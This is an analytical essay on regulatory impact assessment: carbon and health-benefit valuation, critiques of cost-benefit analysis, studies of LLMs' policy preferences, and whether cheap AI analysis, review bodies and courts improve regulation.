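The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Until 2008, agencies usually assigned no value to this harm, which in effect counted it as zero. That year a federal appeals court rejected a fuel economy rule for this reason, holding that the value was "certainly not zero". The Obama administration then set a common figure for agencies to use, and later administrations kept changing it.

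| Administration | Value of a ton emitted in 2020 | Harm counted | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 | about $50 | worldwide | 3 percent |
| Trump, first term | $1 to $7 | United States only | 7 and 3 percent |
| Biden, 2021 | $51 | worldwide | 3 percent |
| Biden's EPA, 2023 | $190 | worldwide | 2 percent |
| Trump, 2025 | none, unless a statute requires one | – | – |

Almost all of the first fall in the US government's estimate of the social cost of carbon came from two value judgements. Excluding harm outside the United States cut the estimate from about $50 to $7 a ton at the same 3 percent discount rate, and raising the rate to 7 percent cut it to $1. The later rise came partly from new science and partly from another value judgement, a lower discount rate, but the headline numbers alone did not show how much came from each. At a 2.5 percent rate, the estimate rose from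 $76 in 2021 to $120 in 2023 because EPA used newer models of the climate and the damage it causes. Lowering the rate to 2 percent then raised the estimate to $190.

### The health benefits of cleaner air

Health benefits had seemed more secure than the carbon figure. Avoided deaths from fine particles and ozone account for most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades, according to Resources for the Future. Presidents of both parties since Carter had endorsed the value of a statistical life. The first Trump administration left some particle benefits out of a proposal on mercury, and Biden's EPA put such benefits back.

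Then, in its January 2026 analysis of the combustion turbine standards, EPA (2026) said it would stop putting a money value on any benefits of reducing the two pollutants, though it would still report the tons emitted. EPA argued that its single best estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It had often used a national average value per ton, although a ton does more harm upwind of a city than in a desert. It also considered the harm most doubtful where the air already meets national limits, as it now does in more places.

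EPA was less cautious about costs. It had no data on the controls the rule called for on smaller turbines, so it used the cost of another technology and acknowledged that the result was probably too high. It assumed that companies would build two to four turbines of a new, efficient type every five years. It counted thirty years of fuel savings from those turbines, but counted operating costs for the turbines facing stricter limits only through 2032. It calculated total savings of $34 million to $87 million at a 3 percent discount rate. Its yearly projections for nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, add up to between a 765-ton cut and a 220-ton increase by 2032. The dollar total would be the same whether the rule made the air slightly better or slightly worse.

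Resources for the Future replied that scientific panels had reviewed EPA's methods for decades and that EPA had routinely published ranges alongside its best estimates. It added that the national limits are policy choices and that most experts EPA consulted saw no level below which particles become harmless. But EPA's old practice was also slanted. When it tightened the particle limit in 2024, it announced the top of its range, "as much as $77" in health benefits for every dollar spent. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) accepts that EPA used to exaggerate these benefits but still rejects removing them from the cost-benefit analysis.

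An EPA spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that not monetizing health effects does not mean ignoring them, and the agency promised to resume monetizing them once its models were good enough. Officials can weigh an effect that has no dollar value, but the test is whether they do so when all the monetized effects favor the opposite decision. That September, EPA repealed most of its greenhouse gas standards for power plants, which it estimated would save up to $310 billion (EPA fact sheet, 2026). In November, researchers at Resources for the Future estimated that the health benefits lost through the repeal were worth more than twice those savings. The researchers had a stake in the argument, and their total depends on the methods EPA had dropped. But even if the lost health benefits were worth only half their estimate, they would still cancel the savings.

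Opponents, including the Environmental Defense Fund in a filing on the turbine rule, have called the omission unlawful, but they may struggle to prove it. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR, in remarks republished by his law firm (Bracewell, 2026), that courts require the agency to consider both costs and benefits but have never told it how.

### Entrenchment or capture

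In the United States, defaults that few people outside the field notice have become entrenched. Examples are the 7 percent discount rate and the practice of adding up dollars without weighting them by who gains or loses. That practice continued after the 2023 revision, which allowed weights but did not require them. Defaults that decide whether a well-known policy survives have changed with the presidency. The social cost of carbon changed with each of the last three changes of government, and the value assigned to reducing particle pollution is now changing too.

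Entrenchment and capture can also work together, because an old default gives a new government a respectable method to go back to. In 2025 Trump didn't have to design a new method because he could return to the 2003 circular, which had high discount rates and had long been used by both parties.

It may be legitimate for an election to change these numbers, because how much Americans owe to foreigners or to people not yet born is a political question that voters may answer differently every four years. The problem in 2026 was that EPA attributed its change to scientific uncertainty, so the public debate was about the shape of a dose-response curve when much of the disagreement was about how far to regulate power plants. These are also only a handful of changes in one country, too few to predict how long a legislature's defaults would last elsewhere.

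### Is the method itself biased?

The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling made the best-known case against benefit-cost analysis in *Priceless* (2004) and earlier work. They start from the premise that prices can't express what people value about life, health and nature. A worker who accepts a risk for higher wages has not agreed to let a factory impose the same risk on a stranger. Cass Sunstein, the law professor who ran OIRA under Obama, replies that a government with limited money puts an implicit price on safety whatever it does, and that writing the price down at least makes it consistent. He is right that the trade-offs are unavoidable, but one price need not suit every risk. The 277 studies in an OECD review that Resources for the Future cites measure only what people will pay.

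Ackerman and Heinzerling's second premise is that discounting trivializes harm to the future. Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore, who defend the method, support this premise in *Retaking Rationality* (2008). They distinguish between a harm that one person suffers later in life and a harm that falls on another generation. People often prefer to delay harm to themselves, but that gives them no right to shift it to somebody else. Revesz and Livermore conclude that analysts should change how they discount but keep the rest of the method.

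The third premise is that a total doesn't show who gains and who loses. Sunstein's answer depends on who pays. Suppose a drinking water rule adds $100 to every household's bill, and a poor household values the cleaner water at $60. Valuing the water at $150 because richer people would pay that much doesn't help the poor household, which still loses $40 on balance. If a chemical company pays instead, the household gains $60 worth of cleaner water for free, and the argument no longer applies. For such cases the law professor Matthew Adler recommends weights like those in the 2023 revision. Many economists object that taxes and benefits redistribute money at lower cost than regulation does. That works only if the legislature then adjusts taxes, which a benefit-cost analysis of a water rule can't force it to do.

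The law professor David Driesen made a fourth charge in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis Neutral?* (2006), arguing that the method works against regulation in practice. He looked at environmental, health and safety rules that OIRA had significantly changed in 2001 and 2002, and found that nearly all the changes weakened protection and none strengthened it. This is serious evidence about OIRA under one president, but it doesn't show whether the method or the officials using it caused the pattern. Revesz and Livermore argue that the method came to work against regulation because environmental groups refused to take part in benefit-cost analysis, which let industry shape its conventions. The lead phasedown and the very large benefits EPA used to report for clean air show that the method can also favor strict rules.

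Reformers and critics agree that the method contains values, but the reformers want to repair it and the critics want to give it up. Events since 2023 are awkward for both. The reformers got much of what they wanted when OIRA, under Revesz, issued the new circular with a lower discount rate and income weights, but they lost it to a single executive order. The critics had argued against pricing lives, but when EPA stopped pricing them, it used the remaining dollar figures to advertise deregulation. Heinzerling could answer that she never wanted costs to stand alone. She and Ackerman prefer laws that require the best available pollution controls to laws that weigh costs against lives. A legislature can choose such laws, but an agency can't avoid the comparison if its statute or the president requires it.

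### Preferences in AI models

Language models have value defaults too, which they acquire in training. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, summarize a study in which David Rozado gave 24 models eleven political orientation tests. Models trained further on human feedback leaned left, and models without that training gave no consistent answers. A questionnaire is a poor guide to how a model would treat a bill, so Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked four models to divide a budget.

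In April 2026, researchers told GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to act as public policy experts and divide a national social budget among twelve areas. The budget was $390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany. The instructions described each country's main problems, such as youth unemployment and a housing crisis in Spain, or the integration of refugees in Germany. Each model produced six budgets per country, for a total of 48, which the researchers compared with approximate real spending.

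| Area | Average of the four models | Approximate real share |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% in Spain, 14.1% in Germany | 40–45% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9% |
| Housing | 8.7% in Spain, 8.2% in Germany | 2% |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models reflect what people talk about more than what governments spend. But part of the pension gap comes from how they made the comparison. The models had to divide spending among twelve areas, including education, justice and the environment, while the real shares of pensions, health and the other social programs add up to roughly 100 percent without those areas. Models that had to fund more areas were bound to give less to each. This can't explain why housing got four times its real share, but the instructions may, since they mentioned housing shortages in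 both countries. A departure from current spending also isn't necessarily an error. Governments pay pensions because they promised them decades ago, and an adviser may reasonably think a country should spend more on housing.

The differences between the models are better evidence of built-in preferences, because all four had the same instructions. For Spain, Claude gave pensions and older people 25.6 percent and GPT-4o gave them 7.9 percent, a difference of about $69 billion a year. Claude's six Spanish runs all fell between about 24 and 26 percent, so the difference was not chance. DeepSeek was less consistent, and its share for health in Spain ranged from 7 to 24 percent. The averages are more reliable than the paper's significance tests. One reported test statistic is 49.5, but six runs from each of four models can't produce a value above 21.6, so the tests probably counted subcategories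 as separate runs.

A model's country of origin did not predict its budget. Claude, an American model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, had the most similar spending patterns, with a correlation of 0.99 for Spain. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each gave Spain and Germany almost the same budget, while Claude put pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may adapt better to each country, but nobody seems to have repeated the exercise with them.

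These preferences could spread to the people who use the models. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to a politically slanted model. Participants moved towards the model's position even when it conflicted with their own politics. Knowing more about AI reduced the effect but did not remove it.

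### Writing the weights down

A designer can also choose an AI system's values openly. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that scores AI policies on five priorities: safety, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. Each priority has a list of items with published weights. Testing requirements, for instance, count for 25 percent of the safety score, and whistleblower protection counts for 10 percent. A bill that scores 80 on testing and 20 on whistleblower protection gets 22 points from these two items, and a bill with the scores reversed gets 13. Anyone who thinks whistleblower protection matters more can download the code and change the weights.

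The tool cuts a document into 200-word passages and measures how close each one is in meaning to each item, then keeps the closest match. The team developed it with 91 policies and 24 expert interviews, then tried it on 883 more documents. The tool measures only emphasis and doesn't distinguish between promoting something and restricting it, so a bill abolishing safety tests could score much like a bill requiring them.

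The team also had six commercial models score the same items, and the results varied widely. For the AI provisions of an American defense act, Gemini 3 Pro gave national security 71.3 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave it 38.75. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, Gemini and Grok 4.1 gave competition 100 and industrial policy almost nothing, while the team's tool gave them 50 and 39. Carvão and colleagues say that the commercial models reduce a law to its headline theme. But their own tool gave the defense act 49 points for competition, which looks too high, and they acknowledge that its similarity measure pushes scores towards the middle. The disagreement among the six models is harder to dismiss. They all used the same written rubric, which fixed what to look for but left each model to judge how much of it was there.

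Even with the weights published, the experts found them too abstract to dispute as numbers and instead discussed which items belonged on the list. Some wanted separate scores for energy or workers, which the team had left out or placed under other headings.

### A printed rate and a trained preference

Anyone can look up the 7 percent discount rate, recalculate a result at 2 percent and complain to OMB. EPA published its reasons for dropping health benefits, so economists could answer them point by point within weeks. Neither default changed as a result, but critics could see both choices, and the next president can reverse either one with a published order.

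A language model's preferences are spread through billions of numerical weights rather than written in a sentence someone can point to, and outsiders can only infer them from the model's answers, as Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán did. A legislature can make some decisions for the model, such as which discount rate to use and how to count the poor. It would be much harder to list in advance every smaller judgement, such as which side effects are worth looking for or which of two conflicting studies to believe.

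The supplier can also change the preference without meaning to. Suppose a parliament's system assesses a housing bill in March and a pension bill in October, and the supplier updates the model in between. The two results may rest on different values, although nobody in the parliament chose to change them. Keeping the old version would prevent this for as long as the supplier agrees to run it.

Circular A-4 applies only to US agencies, whereas a popular model could advise dozens of legislatures. If the model undervalued pensions, its advice to every legislature would share that error, and the legislatures could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Voters can remove a government that chose a discount rate, but they have no vote on how a foreign company trains its model.

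A preference that no official can edit is harder for a new government to control, but governments can still influence it indirectly. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. A company that wants those contracts has a reason to retrain its model, and if it sells the same model abroad, foreign legislatures that use it would get the new values too.

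## Whether cheaper and more capable analysis removes the old obstacles

Nearly all the analyses described so far took skilled people months to write. An AI system can read thousands of studies, run a cost model overnight and draft a report in minutes. If past analyses were incomplete or late mainly because agencies had too few economists, a legislature with AI could learn little from fifty years of those failures. Some officials seem to think about rulemaking this way. According to Tech Policy Press's *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, the US Transportation Department expects Gemini to do most of the work of writing its rules and plans to be the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort.

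Some failures of regulatory impact assessment come from shortages of staff, time or the means to handle data. Others come from incentives and law, and those obstacles remain however many analysts an agency has. Its leaders may have already made up their minds, a statute may forbid them to weigh costs, or they may get no reward for being right.

A rough way to separate the two is to ask whether a failure would have disappeared with ten times as many analysts. More analysts would probably have replaced the six-year-old blood lead data in EPA's 2008 analysis. They would probably not have made EPA compare alternatives for the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which it already had the resources to do. No number of analysts would have let EPA use cost to set limits on outdoor air pollutants, because the Clean Air Act forbids it.

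Computers made calculation far cheaper during the 1980s and 1990s, yet American environmental analyses contained almost exactly as many of the items on Hahn and Dudley's checklist after 1990 as before. Estimates of transport costs did not improve in 70 years, although engineers went from slide rules to software. This history is only suggestive about AI, because computers did little of the reading and writing that take up an analyst's time, and AI does both. EPA's case studies also suggest that bigger budgets generally bought better analyses.

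### What analysis has cost

Hahn and Tetlock's estimate of $72 million a year for 100 major rules comes to $720,000 a rule, and the 15 analyses that EPA reviewed cost a little under $700,000 each. Environmental impact statements tend to cost more, though few agencies keep records. GAO reported in 2014 that the Energy Department had paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per statement over ten years, and an average of $6.6 million because a few were enormous. In *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines*, the White House Council on Environmental Quality (2020) found that statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average.

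For a rule that affects the economy by $100 million a year, a $720,000 analysis costs less than 1 percent of one year's effect. An agency that skips analyzing an alternative to such a rule is probably not doing it to save money. But analyzing 2,000 bills a year at that price would cost a legislature $1.4 billion, so legislatures leave most bills unanalyzed. Cheap analysis would matter most for those bills.

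Delay is harder to measure. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that analysis requirements and demanding judges had "ossified" American rulemaking, causing agencies to regulate slowly, drop proposals or look for ways around the process. Supporters of regulation often blame benefit-cost analysis in particular, according to the Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification*. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* mentions an EPA rule that took five years of analysis and a worker safety rule that spent three years at OIRA, but argues that such cases are unusual.

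*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee 2012) checked the claim against rules the Interior Department proposed between 1950 and 1990. It compared proposals from before 1976 with later ones, because the new burdens had supposedly taken hold by that year.

| Interior Department proposals | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Of those, final within 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
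| Of those, final within a year | about 90% | about 65% |

The department also issued over 50 percent more rules a year in the later period, so rulemaking slowed but didn't stop. The increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because Congress had given the department new work, such as listing endangered species, and might have got even more rules without the extra procedures. The researchers also couldn't count rules that the process deterred officials from proposing.

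Two other studies cast doubt on the claim. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints might speed rules up, though this effect shrank or disappeared once a proposal had been pending for a long time. An earlier study of 150 EPA rules, described in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

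The law professor Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that the problem affects only the hundred or so rules a year with the highest stakes, and that much of the delay comes before the agency publishes a proposal. A study of 90 EPA rules had found an average of four years of work before the proposal and one and a half years after it. Pierce applied that ratio to the Interior Department and concluded that a rule that took two years after its proposal had taken more than seven in total. That extrapolation is weak, because rules on toxic air pollution and rules on hunting on federal land need very different amounts of preparation. But he is right that an average over thousands of routine rules can hide delay in the few that require a full impact analysis. He also concedes that most studies of those few rules covered only one or a handful.

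None of these studies isolates the time the economists took. Pierce mainly blames the courts. If the impact analysis held up a rule for one year out of five and a half, and AI cut that year to a month, the rule would still take more than four and a half years.

AI could also add delay if judges distrust it. Lauren McFerran, who runs a technology institute for the American labor federation AFL-CIO, told Government Executive (2026) that relying too heavily on AI could bring more scrutiny from judges, who look for a rational connection between an agency's evidence and its decision. Legislatures face much less of this risk because courts don't usually ask them for reasons.

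### Short and early analysis

Agencies could keep their analyses short even as analysis gets cheaper. In *What's Wrong with the Back of the Envelope?* (2017), Carrigan and Shapiro proposed that agencies publish a rough analysis of several options well before they propose a rule. Agencies currently publish the analysis with the proposal, after making many of the key decisions, as the two explain in their summary for The Regulatory Review, *Improving Benefit-Cost Analysis by Making It Simpler* (2016). Ideally, the agency would not say which option it preferred. Some of the options would differ only slightly, so that readers could see what a somewhat stricter or looser rule would cost and achieve.

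The rough analysis would aim for the right order of magnitude. Carrigan and Shapiro mock a workplace safety analysis that put the cost of a rule at $2,102,747,140, and argue that rough figures are often enough. Of 109 rules in an earlier study by Shapiro and Morrall, fewer than 15 percent had estimated net benefits between zero and $100 million, while 27 percent had more than $1 billion. An error of a few hundred million dollars would not turn a billion-dollar net benefit into a net cost. However, the agencies made these estimates themselves, and inflating a rule's benefits would also move its estimated net benefits away from zero.

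AI could make this kind of analysis practical for bills, and even for amendments that members see only hours before a vote. Suppose an amendment would extend a safety law from firms with at least 50 workers to firms with at least 20. An AI system could look up how many more firms the law would cover, multiply by a rough cost per firm, estimate the injuries avoided, and repeat the calculation for thresholds of 10, 30 and 40. Members would know within minutes whether they were arguing about $20 million or $2 billion. A sponsor could run the same comparison before choosing a threshold, but having the tool would not oblige the sponsor to do so.

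The proposal has a weakness that AI makes much worse. Carrigan and Shapiro expected it to work because dense analysis is expensive. An agency that wants to hide a poor choice can bury its assumptions in hundreds of pages, but if only one option gets that treatment, everyone can see which one the agency favors. It has to bury them all. It will do so only if

B > n × c

where B is what getting its way is worth to the agency, n is the number of options and c is the cost of a dense analysis of each. Suppose the agency would spend up to $2 million to get its way and has to cover five options. At $720,000 each, hiding the choice would cost $3.6 million, so the agency publishes something readable. If AI brings the cost down to $10,000 each, hiding it costs $50,000.

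Years before AI could write such studies, Carrigan and Shapiro warned that the reform could backfire if agencies could produce more dense studies by copying and pasting. They doubted that page limits would help, since agencies would then know exactly how to avoid detection. They preferred to reward clarity. An agency that published a clear early analysis could get a lighter review later, or even skip the full analysis, while one that published an impenetrable analysis would get a harsher review.

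### Caputo and Broughel

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, thinks AI can help readers understand dense analysis. Governments need experts to handle complicated problems, but the more expert an agency becomes, the less judges, legislators and citizens can understand what it does. Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts and Congress responded to this problem by requiring records and reasons, but these piled up until the paperwork was also hard to follow. EPA's recent revision of its fine particle limit changed one number, yet it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble.

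Earlier technologies made government more complicated but left people to read the results. Caputo argues that AI can do some of the reading. It could translate technical material, point out the assumptions a conclusion depends on, and let outsiders question a huge record at little cost. An agency could then be both expert and open to inspection. He thinks current systems could support much of this, with testing and legal safeguards. He treats AI that verifies the substance of an agency's reasoning as more speculative.

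In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (August 2026), James Broughel, an economist formerly at the Mercatus Center, replied to a shorter essay in which Caputo made a similar case. Broughel argues that Caputo describes how an agency produces decisions but not what its officials want. Making the reasoning easier to inspect helps only if the published reasoning led to the decision. If officials decide first and write the reasons afterwards, AI will give them better justifications for the same decisions. Broughel concludes that government needs reforms that hold agencies accountable for outcomes.

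The record mostly supports Broughel on this point. Economists at several agencies have said they were asked to analyze decisions their superiors had already made, and faster analysis would not solve that problem. But Caputo's argument doesn't depend on officials being sincere. An official with a hidden motive still has to publish reasons, and a reader with good tools can check whether those reasons are sound.

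### When polish costs nothing

American agencies must invite public comments on a proposed rule and risk losing in court if they ignore an important one. Officials can't directly observe whether a commenter has something at stake or something worth saying. Broughel's most original point is that they could once infer that a sender probably had both from the expense of a detailed technical comment, which used to require expertise and perhaps a lawyer.

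Suppose 100 firms know something useful about a proposed rule and would each spend up to $5,000 to tell the agency. Another 1,000 people have no useful information but would each spend up to $20 to influence the result. When an expert-sounding comment costs $5,000, only the 100 firms send one, and officials can take every one seriously. When it costs $5, all 1,100 send one, and only about 9 percent contain anything useful. The firms' comments are as good as before, but officials can no longer tell them from the rest by how they look.

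Broughel compares this to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. Officials who can't tell informed comments from empty ones may discount them all, which gives informed people less reason to write.

He points out that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules were fabricated, before generative AI made plausible comments almost free to produce. That case shows how easily someone can fake the number of people who hold an opinion. It is weaker evidence that expertise is just as easy to fake, which his argument depends on.

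The old signal was also unfair, because a polished comment reflected the sender's money as well as their knowledge, and large companies have long dominated the process. A nurse or the owner of a small garage may know exactly how a rule would fail but not how to write a regulatory comment. AI helps those people too, so some of the new polished comments will be worth reading. Officials will have to judge comments by their content, such as data that someone can check, or by the sender's verified identity.

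It isn't clear how much agencies stand to lose. Broughel cites a GAO survey in which almost all of 52 program offices said comments had led to at least some substantive change in their final rules. But Carrigan and Shapiro cite studies finding that agencies rarely change their proposals significantly. Both could be true if most of the changes are small. Officials may also have wanted to appear responsive in the survey.

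Agencies have begun to use AI to cope with the volume of comments. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule, and that the Transportation Department uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment. This saves time, but support and opposition are the easiest to fake in bulk. A tool that identified new facts would be more useful. Legislatures have the same problem with letters to members and evidence submitted to committees, and usually have fewer people to read them.

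### Giving the overseers the same tools

In a note published above the essay, Caputo agreed with Broughel that agencies need a reason to use AI well and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks AI could help create that reason, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to oversee agencies' decisions directly. An agency that expects critics to find its weak assumptions quickly has more reason to fix them first.

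People outside government have started to build such tools. Beckett (2026), in *When AI meets weaponized incompetence*, describes an AI agent he is making to request documents from the European Commission, which he says often ignores requests for months. The agent would let him keep asking with little effort. If thousands of people built one, officials would face the same surge of easily produced submissions that Broughel expects in rulemaking, and Beckett asks whether such agents could overwhelm the bureaucracies.

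Finding a flaw also changes nothing unless somebody can act on it. The appeals court that objected to a zero value for carbon emissions could throw out the rule, but the economists who objected when EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air could only publish their criticism. Better tools would help most where an overseer has the power and the will to act but can't follow the analysis.

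In a legislature, the people with the power to reject a bill less often have a reason to scrutinize its analysis. The majority can reject a bad bill, but it often wants the bill to pass and so has little reason to look for faults. The opposition has a strong reason to look for them but seldom has enough staff. AI could give it a competent analysis of every government bill. That would be a real change, even though the majority could still outvote the opposition. Some members of the majority might not want to defend a figure that their opponents had just publicly discredited.

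### Which obstacles AI removes

AI could plausibly remove most of the obstacles caused by a shortage of labor: stale data, alternatives whose costs nobody had time to estimate, small bills that get no analysis, and amendments that arrive too late for anyone to study. It can't supply measurements that nobody took, so forecasts will stay hard to check until governments collect data on what their laws do.

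Even the gain in labor isn't certain, because a government can use AI to save money instead. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes the Trump administration as working against itself on administrative capacity by making deep cuts to government institutions. An agency that replaces its economists with an AI system may produce more analyses but have nobody left who can tell when one is wrong. Leaders can also use up the time saved by shortening deadlines, as the Transportation Department's 30-day target would.

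AI does not remove legal obstacles, though a legislature can do so by changing the statute. AI also does little to change the incentives of a sponsor who has already promised the bill to supporters, or of an official whose career depends on issuing rules rather than on accurate forecasts. But by making analysis cheaper, it can weaken an official's excuse that an obvious alternative is too expensive to study.

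Cheaper analysis worsens the obstacles that high costs used to limit. Cost restricted how many dense analyses an agency could use to shield its decisions from scrutiny, how many versions of a bill a sponsor could test for a favorable score, and how many expert-sounding comments an official had to read. If a legislature buys AI only for the people who write analyses, it will have more to read and no better way to judge it.

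## Who reviews an analysis and who can challenge it

Most governments that require impact analyses have someone other than the author check them. These reviewers differ in who appoints them and what they can do about a bad analysis.

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| OIRA (US) | The president | Returning a rule to the agency |
| Regulatory Scrutiny Board (EU) | The European Commission, partly from its own staff | A negative opinion, which sends the draft back |
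| Regulatory Policy Committee (UK) | Ministers, after an open competition | Publishing a "not fit for purpose" rating |
| Peer reviewers | Usually the agency itself | Criticism that the agency has to answer |
| Federal courts (US) | The president and Senate, for life | Striking down the rule |

### Review bodies

OIRA is the most powerful of the three review bodies because the president can back it up. But *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig and Fike, 2013) points out that its two jobs can conflict. OIRA holds agencies to the standards for analysis, and it makes sure that their rules reflect the president's policies. It can't do both when the president wants a rule that has a poor analysis.

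Ellig and Fike looked for an effect of OIRA review on the quality of agencies' analyses, because earlier studies had found little sign that OIRA made rules more cost-effective. They matched the Mercatus Center's Report Card scores for major rules proposed from 2008 to 2010 with records of how agencies and OIRA had handled each rule. Analyses scored higher when OIRA had reviewed them for longer, and when the agency had asked the public for information or consulted state and local governments before proposing the rule.

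Public meetings before the proposal did not seem to help and may have done harm. Ellig and Fike suggest that interest groups may reach a deal at such meetings, leaving analysts little reason to try hard, or that the agency may not bother to write down what everyone there heard. According to the Mercatus Center's summary of the version published in 2016, extra days of review brought diminishing gains, and scores were lower when OIRA had only an acting head.

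These correlations don't show that longer review causes better analysis. An important rule may get more time from both the agency's economists and OIRA, so better analysis and longer review would go together even if OIRA's staff changed nothing. An agency that takes analysis seriously is probably also more likely to ask for information early. But if OIRA keeps the worst drafts longest, the study understates what review achieves. The scorers saw only the published analyses, not the drafts OIRA received, so they couldn't measure any improvement directly.

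Ellig and Fike added case studies for this reason. The Food and Drug Administration revised its analysis of graphic warnings on cigarette packs while OIRA was reviewing it, to acknowledge that the benefits might be zero and to compare the cost-effectiveness of alternative versions. The Energy Department revised some of its estimates for refrigerator standards after publishing a preliminary analysis for comment. Review and consultation can clearly help, but a few chosen examples can't show how often they do.

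Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee rates both first and final drafts, so its figures come closer to measuring the effect of review. Most assessments that fail at first submission eventually pass. But departments have not learned to write better first drafts. The share that passed at first submission fell from 82 percent in 2020–21 to 59 percent in 2023–24 (Regulatory Policy Committee, *RPC publishes Corporate Report for 2023-24*, 2024). Departments may have come to rely on the committee to find faults, or their proposals may have become harder to assess.

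The committee can't stop a government that ignores it, and publicity evidently isn't enough to make departments comply. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Government impact assessments increasingly poor quality and too late* (2023) reports that by March 2023 the committee had given its worst rating to eight measures in about two years, after none between 2016 and 2020. One was a bill on gene-edited plants and animals, which Parliament passed anyway. In *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* (2026), the committee's chair, Gibson, counted 40 overdue, legally required reviews of existing regulations. The number had been 47 in May, and the departments' top officials had promised to fix the problem.

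Review bodies have also tried to get involved sooner. A 2023 framework moved the British committee's scrutiny to an earlier stage, when departments are still explaining why they want to regulate and choosing between options. The Swedish Better Regulation Council (2026) wants to see assessments earlier and to be able to ask for bad ones to be resubmitted.

Under the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the Regulatory Scrutiny Board will still give formal opinions, including negative ones, on major proposals, but only recommendations on "targeted" changes to existing law and on urgent proposals. In the most urgent cases, the responsible commissioner can waive the usual requirements, and the Commission then has up to three months after adopting the proposal to publish an analysis.

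In *Deregulating Better Regulation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the law professor Alberto Alemanno objects that the Commission itself decides which proposals count as targeted or urgent, and that the board can't review that decision. One ground for urgency is "political context", which a government can create for itself. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission had not properly justified its claims of urgency in three cases. The Commission replies that the board will see proposals that currently bypass it. That would be a real gain, because many proposals had no assessment in 2025. But a sponsor with a weak analysis would have good reason to call its proposal urgent.

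None of this covers the changes legislators later make to a proposal. The Commission notes that the European Parliament used to assess the impact of some of its own substantial amendments but has stopped, and that the Council has never done so for its amendments.

Outside peer review is common for the science behind a rule and less common for the economics. OMB's 2004 bulletin on peer review required American agencies to have influential scientific work reviewed before release. The bulletin covered the data and models behind an impact analysis but exempted the analysis itself because OIRA and other agencies would review it. Peer reviewers can therefore approve a sound model that the agency then uses with a misleading baseline. Nobody seems to have measured whether peer review makes the final forecasts more accurate.

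### Courts

The presidential orders on impact analysis each contain a sentence that prevents anyone from enforcing them in court. Judges can still examine an analysis if a statute requires the agency to consider economic effects, or if the agency relies on the analysis to defend its rule.

The best-known case is *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had adopted a rule to help shareholders replace company directors. A company would have to list candidates nominated by shareholders who had held at least 3 percent of its voting power for three years. The law required the SEC to consider the rule's effect on efficiency, competition and capital formation.

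A federal appeals court struck the rule down because of flaws in the analysis. The SEC had predicted that companies would perform better, but the court found its evidence unpersuasive and thought it had dismissed contrary studies too easily. The SEC expected companies to spend money opposing the shareholders' candidates but did not estimate how much. It also did not properly address the objection that union and public pension funds might use the rule to win concessions on other matters. OIRA did not review the SEC's rules at the time, so the court was the only outside check with any power. The SEC then hired more economists and, in 2012, issued new guidance that gave them a larger role.

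Critics of the decision thought the judges had replaced the agency's reading of a disputed literature with their own and demanded numbers that nobody could supply. Caroline Cecot and Kip Viscusi (2015) were more optimistic about judges in *Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a survey of several decades of federal court decisions. They found that some courts had examined agencies' assumptions, methods and omissions closely while others had been very deferential, and they concluded that judges could review these analyses usefully. But a survey of decisions covers only the rules that somebody challenged in court, and it can't show whether agencies responded with better analyses or just longer ones.

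The fear of a lawsuit can stop an agency from regulating, as well as make its analyses longer and more defensive. In 1991 an appeals court threw out most of EPA's ban on asbestos products, partly because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome alternatives. The analysis had serious faults, but after the ruling EPA made almost no use of its power to ban existing chemicals until Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

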